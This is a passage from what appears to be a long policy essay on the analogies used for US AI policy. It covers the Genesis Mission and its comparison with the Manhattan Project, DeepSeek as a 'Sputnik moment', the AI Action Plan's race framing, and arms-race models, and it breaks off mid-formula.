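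The Department of Energy (2026) announced at the same time that companies and other partners had pledged more than $800 million. The total includes computing credits, access to AI models and staff expertise as well as cash, so it is hard to compare with a research budget.

In October the department added 12 large awards worth $159 million and six small ones, and counted 297 projects for the year. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and MIT will work on the physics of fundamental particles. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the White House's new term for AI throughout. The awards are university and laboratory research grants, though a reader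 who saw "superintelligence" and "Manhattan Project" together might picture something like Aschenbrenner's secret government laboratory.

The official aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, but there is no agreed way to measure this. The July and October announcements gave figures for proposals, awards and partners rather than discoveries. That is reasonable for three-year projects that had barely begun, but it leaves the programme's main promise untested.

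### The dispute over research funds

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on Genesis, thinks the department has mostly relabelled money it already had. The December package included $79 million for a long-running scientific computing programme and $16 million for DIII-D, an existing fusion experiment. As Lockwood understands it, the department took the $293 million from its research offices' budgets, and the offices then had to compete to get it back.

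The Institute for Progress paper *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* largely supports this, tracing most of the funding to the department's regular budget. The institute is a think tank that wants the programme to succeed. A 2025 budget law did give the department some new money, with $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in November Gil pushed back on claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, and described his plan for an "Internet of Science". The disagreement may partly be about what counts as diversion. If a fusion group wins back its old budget by adding AI to its proposal, Gil can say that fusion research kept its money, and the group can say that it lost the freedom to spend it on something else. But any group that wanted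 the money for work without AI has lost it.

Scientists had worried about this from the start. The journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the department would carve its new AI and fusion offices out of the Office of Science, which spends $8.2 billion a year and is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The Energy Sciences Coalition has asked Congress to reject a proposed $890 million cut to that office's research. At a congressional hearing covered by the American Institute of Physics, Representative Deborah Ross welcomed the Genesis Mission but warned that the administration's cuts to the department would affect the mission.

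Trump's budget request for 2027 would cut the National Science Foundation's funding from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That one-year cut of $4.8 billion is almost as much as all the agencies have committed to Genesis in total. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that Genesis is worth doing but cannot replace the foundation's work. Congress may refuse the cut, but proposing it is hard to reconcile with a mobilisation of science on the scale of the 1940s.

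### How large is Genesis?

Levin and Maas put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP. If American GDP is now about $31 trillion, the same share would be $124 billion a year. If that GDP figure is off by $1 trillion, the result changes by only $4 billion.

The comparison below assumes that agencies will spend their $5 billion in commitments within one year. This overstates Genesis's new annual spending, because the large awards last three years and some of the money is not new. For private investment, the comparison uses IFP's figure of over $100 billion for new data centres. Treating that figure as one year's private AI investment is a rough assumption, because IFP does not tie it to a particular year and it excludes salaries and research.

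| Spending | Amount | Share of $124 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today's GDP | $124 billion | 100% |
| Industry investment in data centres | over $100 billion | about 80% |
| Genesis, all agency commitments in one year | over $5 billion | about 4% |
| Genesis, the same commitments spread over three years | about $1.7 billion a year | about 1.3% |
| Partners' pledges to Genesis | over $0.8 billion | about 0.6% |

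Genesis looks larger when the comparison adjusts only for inflation. American consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945, so the whole Manhattan Project would cost about $36 billion today, and $5 billion would be about a seventh of that. But the economy has grown much faster than prices, and share of GDP better measures a country's effort.

On any of these assumptions, private companies, rather than Genesis, are making the investment comparable in size to the Manhattan Project. Genesis may not need that much money to serve its purpose, because connecting existing computers and datasets should cost far less than building Oak Ridge and Hanford from scratch.

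### Who does the work

Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories lead 87, and companies lead 19. But 157 companies take part, more than the number of universities. The department designed the competition to bring companies in. According to IFP, teams seeking the large awards had to include a national laboratory, a company, and a university or other nonprofit.

Companies also supply much of the technology. At least 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, have signed memorandums with the department. They are expected to contribute computing power, access to models or expertise, and in return they can use the department's data, specialists and facilities. IFP wants the department to make sure that these deals benefit publicly funded scientists and do not simply hand data and money to industry.

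Most of the research is the kind universities normally publish. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* calls the American Science Cloud, the computing environment being built for Genesis, its "open platform". Genesis also has a secret part. Of the 18 challenges the White House announced in July, three concern nuclear weapons or nuclear forensics: designing and certifying weapon components, testing materials for the arsenal, and tracing nuclear material or bomb debris to its source. The programme does continue the Manhattan Project's work in these three. The other 15 include childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the analysis of telescope data.

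The number of goals also weakens the comparison. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the department's own list for Genesis has 26. Groves could judge every contract by whether it brought a bomb closer, but Gil has no common standard for choosing between cheaper nuclear cleanup and better particle accelerators, and each laboratory has members of Congress who will defend its share. IFP recommends a handful of goals with measurable results. One existing challenge is already measurable, since it aims to halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half.

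### Tooze's objection

In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the comparison with the Manhattan Project gets the politics and economics of AI wrong. He traces AI to the private sector and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, and then Wall Street became involved. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was a model of state industrial policy run by experts, and it opened an era of publicly funded university science that the Trump administration strongly opposes.

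Tooze acknowledges that businesses took part in the nuclear build-up. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and notes that private contractors received much of that money and lobbied for the spending to continue. But the state was the customer and decided what to build. In AI, by contrast, the leading figures are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk, people immediately suspect them of seeking regulation that would protect their own companies.

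*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) adds that people who feel uncertain reach for a historical story that ends well, and that the story comforts them partly because nobody states the ending. This is close to Khong's observation that an analogy carries an expectation of success. Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that wanted to slow AI today would have to worry about one.

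Caixin published a Chinese translation of the column, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”*, on 8 October 2026. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who studies technology competition with China, raises a different objection. He told Liu that the contest is a long effort to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to one breakthrough, so a crash programme is the wrong model even if the state runs it.

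Tooze is right about who funds and controls AI, but he understates the government's role in its origins. The National Science Foundation funded research behind AI for decades. IFP credits the Department of Energy and Nvidia with helping to start the use of graphics chips for large-scale computing. One of the department's laboratories began the collection of protein structures on which Google DeepMind later trained AlphaFold. Tooze's criticism also applies better to the AI race in general than to Genesis. Through Genesis, the government is asking companies for help rather than trying to take AI development away from them, which is what one would expect if Tooze is right about who holds the power.

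Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defends the programme as part of a tradition, saying that America's greatest scientific achievements came from "national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions". The White House adds that Genesis will combine data and computers that agencies already own, allowing breakthroughs that none of them could achieve alone. One challenge would use veterans' health records, genetic data and the Energy Department's supercomputers to detect disease earlier. No company could assemble these resources by itself. This is a good case for coordination between agencies, but it does not depend on the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

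### What the name did

So far, the name has not brought Genesis much funding from Congress. Trump requested no money directly for Genesis in his 2027 budget, but he asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum that would support it. The House committee bill left out this request, and the Senate was still deliberating in July 2026. Gil told Axios that Genesis needs larger science budgets and a bipartisan law to outlast political changes. Researchers submitted a record number of proposals, but they had reason to apply whatever the programme was called, especially with other budgets under threat.

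The wartime analogy probably did more to justify urgency. Trump's deadlines followed from the claim that the country was in a race, and Gil made the same case at a Washington think tank in April, saying, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time." The Biden administration had proposed a similar programme, FASST, which never got past planning. Genesis had a presidential order behind it, and an order can set deadlines whatever the programme is called, so the wartime name may not explain why Genesis got further.

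There is less evidence that the name was a message to China. The order describes a race for "global technology dominance" without naming a rival. Gil named China in April, but he was explaining to an American audience why Congress should provide more support. Chinese officials could also judge how serious the effort was from the budget requests rather than the name.

The comparison also strengthened the Department of Energy's case for leading the effort. Trump's order describes the Manhattan Project as a critical basis for the department and its laboratories, and Wright first made the comparison while touring them. The department that grew out of the first Manhattan Project will seem a natural leader to anyone who accepts that AI needs a second, although private companies now have most of the computing power.

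## DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment" of January 2025

In January 2025, ten months before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, American investors and politicians compared an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. A "Sputnik moment" is the sudden discovery that a rival has pulled ahead, and people who use the phrase usually expect a successful national effort to catch up. The comparison implies urgency but no particular programme, so people who want very different policies can all use it.

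### What Sputnik set off

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a metal sphere about 58 centimetres across that did little except send out radio beeps. American officials worried more about the rocket, a version of the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that Soviet engineers had first flown successfully that August. In principle, the missile could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In December, the rocket for the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras.

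The US government responded to Sputnik within a year. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In July President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in one year.

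The education law already had supporters before Sputnik. The Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education several times, but the House had let them die. After the launch, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested to his chairman that they call the next one a defence bill, and it passed. ARPA's most important results had little to do with satellites. In the 1960s it paid for much of the early American research on AI and for the computer network that grew into the internet.

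### The missile gap

Sputnik also fed the fear of a Soviet lead in missiles. Garrison Lovely likened that fear to the commission's case for an AGI race. The CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) dates the worry to 1957, although the agency had drafted its first national estimate of Soviet guided missiles three years earlier. By 1960 American intelligence services expected a large Soviet force within a year but disagreed widely about its size. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record the predictions for mid-1961, which the table compares with later figures.

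| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, predicted in 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, predicted in 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, predicted in 1960 | 50 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Daniel Ellsberg's later account | 4 |

The September figure comes from the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, which explains that new information had forced a "sharp downward revision". The count of four comes from Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at RAND in those years, who attributed it to the 1961 estimate. His count doesn't match the September estimate, but the United States, with about forty missiles, was ahead by either count.

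The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles built in response, predicted the largest Soviet ICBM force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted the smallest. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made more accurate estimates, so American assumptions probably contributed to the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the decade. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* argues that a better assessment could have delayed such weapons.

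*Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a draft CIA paper from 1968, concluded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. It put more weight on the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on analysts, legislators and the public since the summer of 1957. This conclusion obviously suited the CIA, but it is plausible. The rocket that launched Sputnik was an impressive space launcher, but it was a poor weapon because it was enormous and took hours to prepare. The Soviet Union therefore deployed very few of them, which nobody could have guessed from watching a satellite.

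### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, an AI company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built it on V3, a general model it had released in December, and let anyone download the weights of both.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the company's method. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, engineers had V3 produce 16 answers to each question in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Software checked the final answers, and training made the better answers more likely. The engineers did not supply worked examples of human reasoning. R1-Zero's average score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But it tended to mix English and Chinese in one answer, so the engineers added further stages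 of training to produce R1.

The cost of V3 caused more excitement than any other figure. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000, assuming the same rent, for a total of about $5.9 million.

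Many people took this figure for the cost of developing the model. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it calculates the cost of the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. The newsletter Newcomer cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had spent far more than $500 million on hardware. The two figures are compatible because the first covers a training run and the second covers the equipment a company accumulates over several years.

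V3 was efficient for reasons that were already understood. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for the computing needed to train a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes.

### The market and the phrase

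Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday 27 January because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. The company lost $593 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* reported that the shares recovered almost 9 percent the next day. When the shares fell, R1 had been public for a week and the cost of V3 had been public for a month. The date of the DeepSeek shock depended on when investors started paying attention, whereas Sputnik was news everywhere within hours.

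The phrase was in use before R1 was released. More than two weeks before the market fell, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the journalist Reed Albergotti that DeepSeek's success was the industry's "Sputnik moment". *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025) also reports that specialists had been watching the company with admiration for most of a year. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later made the comparison famous by applying it to R1 on X. Lehane worked for a competitor of DeepSeek and Andreessen invested in American AI companies, so both stood to gain if Washington treated AI as a national emergency.

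Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, took up the phrase on 27 January in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He spoke of an "announcement from China by DeepSeek", as if the Chinese state, rather than a private company, had released the product. In longer remarks, published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he recalled that Sputnik had started the space race "and America won". He warned that a country behind in AI would fall behind in its economy, military, science and education. Trump called the release a positive development and a "wakeup call" for American industry.

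### What people asked for, and what they got

Schumer's request for legislation and investment came closest to what happened in 1958. Nearly two years later, Congress had passed nothing comparable to the National Defense Education Act. Trump signed an order on AI education in April 2025 that mostly directed agencies to use existing grants and organise a student competition. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled after Sputnik, whereas Trump has asked Congress to cut it by more than half for 2027.

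Supporters of lighter regulation did better, though they had already won the revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the market fell. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, later said DeepSeek's success supported that decision, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). The success gave him a new argument for the decision but can't have caused it.

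Much of the data-centre construction was planned before the crash. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, on 21 January. Technology companies kept spending after the crash, and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made new power plants and data centres more urgent. This is an odd conclusion to draw from a model that needed unusually little computing, although cheaper AI can increase total demand for computing if people use much more of it.

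Others wanted tighter export controls on chips. *Echoes of Power* (2025) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considered controls crucial to keeping the United States and its allies in the lead. Washington restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 but reversed the decision that summer. Trump then allowed sales of the more powerful H200, a decision Schumer attacked in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*. The most direct response to DeepSeek, though also the smallest, came from Texas and several other states, which banned its app from government devices.

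Both shocks helped policies that already had supporters. In 1958, Sputnik helped supporters of education spending win the votes and money they had failed to get before. In 2025, DeepSeek mostly provided new arguments for decisions already made. A year later, *DeepSought* (Siegler, 2026) called the DeepSeek shock a "Sputnik Moment" that "sputtered", though still a useful lesson.

### One chip as evidence for opposite conclusions

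In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder studied how people in both countries talked about DeepSeek in the months after the release. They compared official American texts with articles from Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, and discussions on Reddit with those on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked for the main way each group described the same physical things. The results fall under three themes, sovereignty, scale and openness, and each theme connects an object (a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights) to a political story.

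Nvidia's H800 chip is the clearest case of American and Chinese sources interpreting the same fact differently. Nvidia had reduced the chip's specifications so that it could sell it in China under American export controls. Official American texts described the H800 as a leak in those controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" the rules through the chip's design and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet took the H800 as proof that the controls had failed. It accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry and said that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate.

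The two publics were interested in other things. Reddit users mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The engineers' account was less flattering to China than the official one and more informative about the state of Chinese technology.

Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, whose results then serve as proof of the race. In their chip example, export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker product, a Chinese company did well with it, and American officials concluded that they needed stronger controls. In their data centre example, the belief that AI needs ever more computing pays for construction, which then makes the belief look correct.

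The study shows that people fitted DeepSeek into stories they already believed, but it cannot show which story was right. Both official accounts were also overstated. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023, so a model trained on them is not in itself evidence of smuggling, and it provides little evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Judging whether the controls worked would require knowing what DeepSeek could have built with unrestricted chips.

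Liu and Widder go further and deny that commentators are merely describing an existing race. They are persuasive about the word "winning", which has no agreed meaning here. But companies in the two countries do compete to attract customers and build better models, and would do so whatever officials called it.

### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment

People had already used the Sputnik comparison for a Western advance in AI that caught China off guard. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called the victories China's Sputnik moment in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. By his account, more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 match.

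In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a world leader by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

Two months is very little time to write a plan for a whole economy, so the dates support Lee less than they seem to. The State Council had listed AI among its internet policy priorities in July 2015, before either match. Chinese ministries issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, and the Obama White House published its own AI strategy that October. The 2017 plan cites the strategies of developed countries as a reason to act.

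AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol is a better candidate for China's Sputnik moment than its win over Ke Jie. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. The professors worked in the field that benefited, so there is reason for some caution about their view. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for Chinese leaders who were already interested in it, much as Sputnik did with education for American leaders.

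A British program's victory in a game had helped to produce the Chinese plan, which then alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication.

### Kimi K3

By 2026 DeepSeek had become a precedent of its own, and commentators could invoke it without mentioning Sputnik. In June the state-run Global Times explained the phrase "DeepSeek moment" as an adaptation of "Sputnik moment" in *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026). The following month the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which topped coding leaderboards within a day. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, according to Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

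Reactions again followed people's existing opinions. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected several reactions within days. Sacks said the release showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, asked why American companies were spending so much more than Chinese ones. Investors also questioned the cost of American AI again, though analysts still expected demand for computing to grow, according to *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026).

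But much of the American technology industry now opposed a tough response. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) says Silicon Valley "revolted" at reports that the government was considering a crackdown on Chinese models. Thorbecke argues that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, because everyone else could go on using the models. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls by using Nvidia chips. The alarm had helped American companies ask for support in 2025, but by 2026 it could hurt many of them.

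### How well the comparison fits

Sputnik is a good precedent for using a shock to win funding for education and research. Much of what Congress funded in 1958 was worth having whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead, so the money was not wasted when the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. A government that wanted to copy this part of the response to Sputnik would train more scientists and fund more basic research, but few of the people who invoked Sputnik in 2025 got either.

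The comparison is much weaker for judging which country is ahead. Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but poor evidence of how many missiles they had. Similarly, R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models with fairly modest resources, but it didn't show that China had more chips or investment, or that its businesses were making better use of AI.

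Outsiders could also check R1 in ways they could never check a Soviet missile. The Bulletin's article, written before the DeepSeek episode, warned that countries could easily fake advances in AI and frighten their rivals into wasteful programmes. But R1's weights were open, so American companies could test the model and reuse DeepSeek's methods at once. Outsiders could not inspect the company's total spending or its stock of chips, the subjects on which American and Chinese officials made their most confident claims.

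## The AI Action Plan and the idea of a race to be won

In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). In the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it, "just like we won the space race". The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it.

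The word "race" is so common in this debate that people hardly notice it is a comparison. It implies that the rivals respond to each other, that there is a finish line, and that the winner keeps the lead. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and the case for giving up safety rules to gain speed depends mostly on the last.

### What the plan asked for

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wanted federal agencies to find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and to review Federal Trade Commission cases from the Biden years that might burden AI companies. They asked the White House budget office to steer some federal money away from states with restrictive AI laws, but said Washington should not stop states from passing "prudent laws". They also wanted faster permits for data centres and power plants.

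The AI Action Plan proposed a virtual testing ground for military autonomous systems and contracts that would give the armed forces priority access to commercial computing in an emergency. Intelligence agencies would regularly compare AI adoption by American and rival forces. The Pentagon would also list tasks to automate and switch permanently to each automated version as soon as practicable once it worked.

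Much of the plan has little to do with removing rules, including its provisions for research on understanding and controlling AI models, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and stricter enforcement of export controls. The plan also blames slow adoption by large organisations partly on distrust of AI and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks, which supports improving rules as much as removing them.

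The plan invokes the stakes of the space race and the American victory in it, but the space race is an odd precedent for the deregulation the plan proposes. The United States reached the Moon through public spending, and NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget in 1966.

### What became law or policy

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. This argument failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, three weeks before the plan came out.

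Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free from cumbersome regulation. In the order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to identify the most burdensome of those laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Trump also asked his advisers to draft for Congress a national standard that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

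Of Trump's three complaints about state laws, only the first, that 50 sets of rules slow companies down, depends on a race. He also objected that some laws, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, could make AI models give false results, and that some states were regulating business beyond their borders, but neither objection has an obvious connection with China.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that only federal law can override state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and largely untested legal theories. The first steps were also slow. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department was the only agency to meet the order's March deadline, by creating its task force in January. The task force had still not sued anyone when Baker Botts published *March 2026 Federal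 Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

The bills that followed offered the states more in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a three-year override of state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026. It would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. State rules would thus give way to a federal regulator, rather than to almost nothing, as under the 2025 moratorium.

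Trump had moved in the same direction in June, when he asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). But the administration still preferred agreements to binding rules. In September, technology companies signed an accord with the White House, and Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

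Military policy changed faster because it needed no vote on state laws. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into various systems. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems don't do what people want. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's request for AI funding had already risen from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

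By December 2026, the race argument had led to executive orders, a litigation task force and military directives, all of which a later president could reverse. The 2025 moratorium had failed, and the latest proposals to override state laws would also impose new duties on AI companies.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competitive build-up of weapons by rival states, each responding to the other. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described the process with two equations in the 1930s. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' stocks of weapons, they change over time as follows:

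- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first country builds more weapons when its rival has more (*ky*), slows down as the cost of its own arsenal grows (*ax*), and has some fixed level of grievance or ambition (*g*). The second country follows the same rule, with *l* and *b* in place of *k* and *a*. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, fear outweighs cost and the build-up escalates without limit. If it is smaller, the two arsenals settle at a stable level. So two countries can respond to each other for decades without escalating endlessly, and either can slow the race by reacting less strongly.

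A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attackers, but its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them or help intruders exploit them.

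Another difficulty is measuring each side's AI capabilities. Governments could at least try to count Soviet missiles, though they got the number badly wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same models and each conclude that it was falling behind, or each conclude that it would win a war.

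### Rivals that respond to each other

There is good evidence that people in the two countries respond to each other. China's 2017 AI plan alarmed Americans. When the Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there pointed out that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

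Like Liu and Widder, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can help create one. They attribute this to the security dilemma. Their explanation is plausible for military AI and national budgets. But Richardson's equations describe two governments, and much of the action and reaction in AI is among American companies that would be rivals even if China had no AI industry.

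The governments may also have different goals. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke it into starting. The scholars in Hatz's review accept that an arms race could still develop in military AI, where each country's armed forces watch the other's.

### The Moon as a finish line

The race to the Moon had a finish line because President Kennedy chose one. The Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and, on 12 April 1961, put the first person into orbit, so it would have won a race to either goal. Eight days later Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". A Moon landing was suitable because it was so difficult that the Soviet lead in rockets would not decide the outcome.

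Winning the race to the Moon gave the United States lasting prestige, because no other country could be first, but it did not give lasting control of space. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972. The Soviet Union had launched the first space station in 1971 and went on building them, and from 2011 to 2020 NASA had to buy seats on Russian rockets to send astronauts into orbit. Kennedy was also less attached to the contest than people remember. In 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together.

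AI has no goal of this kind that both countries accept. The Action Plan says whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This describes market share, which a country can lose the year after winning it. Transformer quotes a similar definition from Sacks, for whom winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

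Officials in the Trump and Biden administrations both spoke of winning the race, but many Biden officials took winning to mean reaching AGI first. They worried that the first country to do so would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Selling chips to China makes some sense if the goal is to sell American technology everywhere, but it helps a rival if the goal is to reach AGI first.

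Trump has also been less consistent than his advisers. Rendall and colleagues quote him in September 2026 as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He did not explain what winning AI would involve, but the slogan implies a single prize.

### What a lasting prize does to the choice

Katzke and Futerman described the US-China contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side races only if it expects the other to. Whether they are right depends heavily on what the winner would gain. Suppose each country can either race or be cautious, which means testing new systems thoroughly and accepting some delay. The points in this table are invented.

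| Our choice | Rival's choice | Our points without a lasting prize | Our points with a lasting prize of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 8 | 8 |
| Race | Cautious | 6 | 11 |
| Cautious | Race | 3 | −2 |
| Race | Race | 4 | 4 |

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the race has no lasting prize, and both countries do best when both are cautious. A country that races against a cautious rival gets 6 points, instead of the 8 it would get by being cautious too, because its temporary advantage does not make up for the accidents.

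Now suppose the winner permanently takes 5 points from the loser. A country that races alone gets 11, and a cautious country with a racing rival gets −2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average stays at 4. Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and both countries average 4 points when they could have had 8. This happens only because the governments have changed their minds about the prize, even though neither has become more aggressive.

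The chance of keeping the prize matters as much as its size. Let *v* be the prize multiplied by the chance that the winner keeps it, and let *p* be the chance that the rival will be cautious. The average results are:

- being cautious: 8*p* + (3 − *v*)(1 − *p*)
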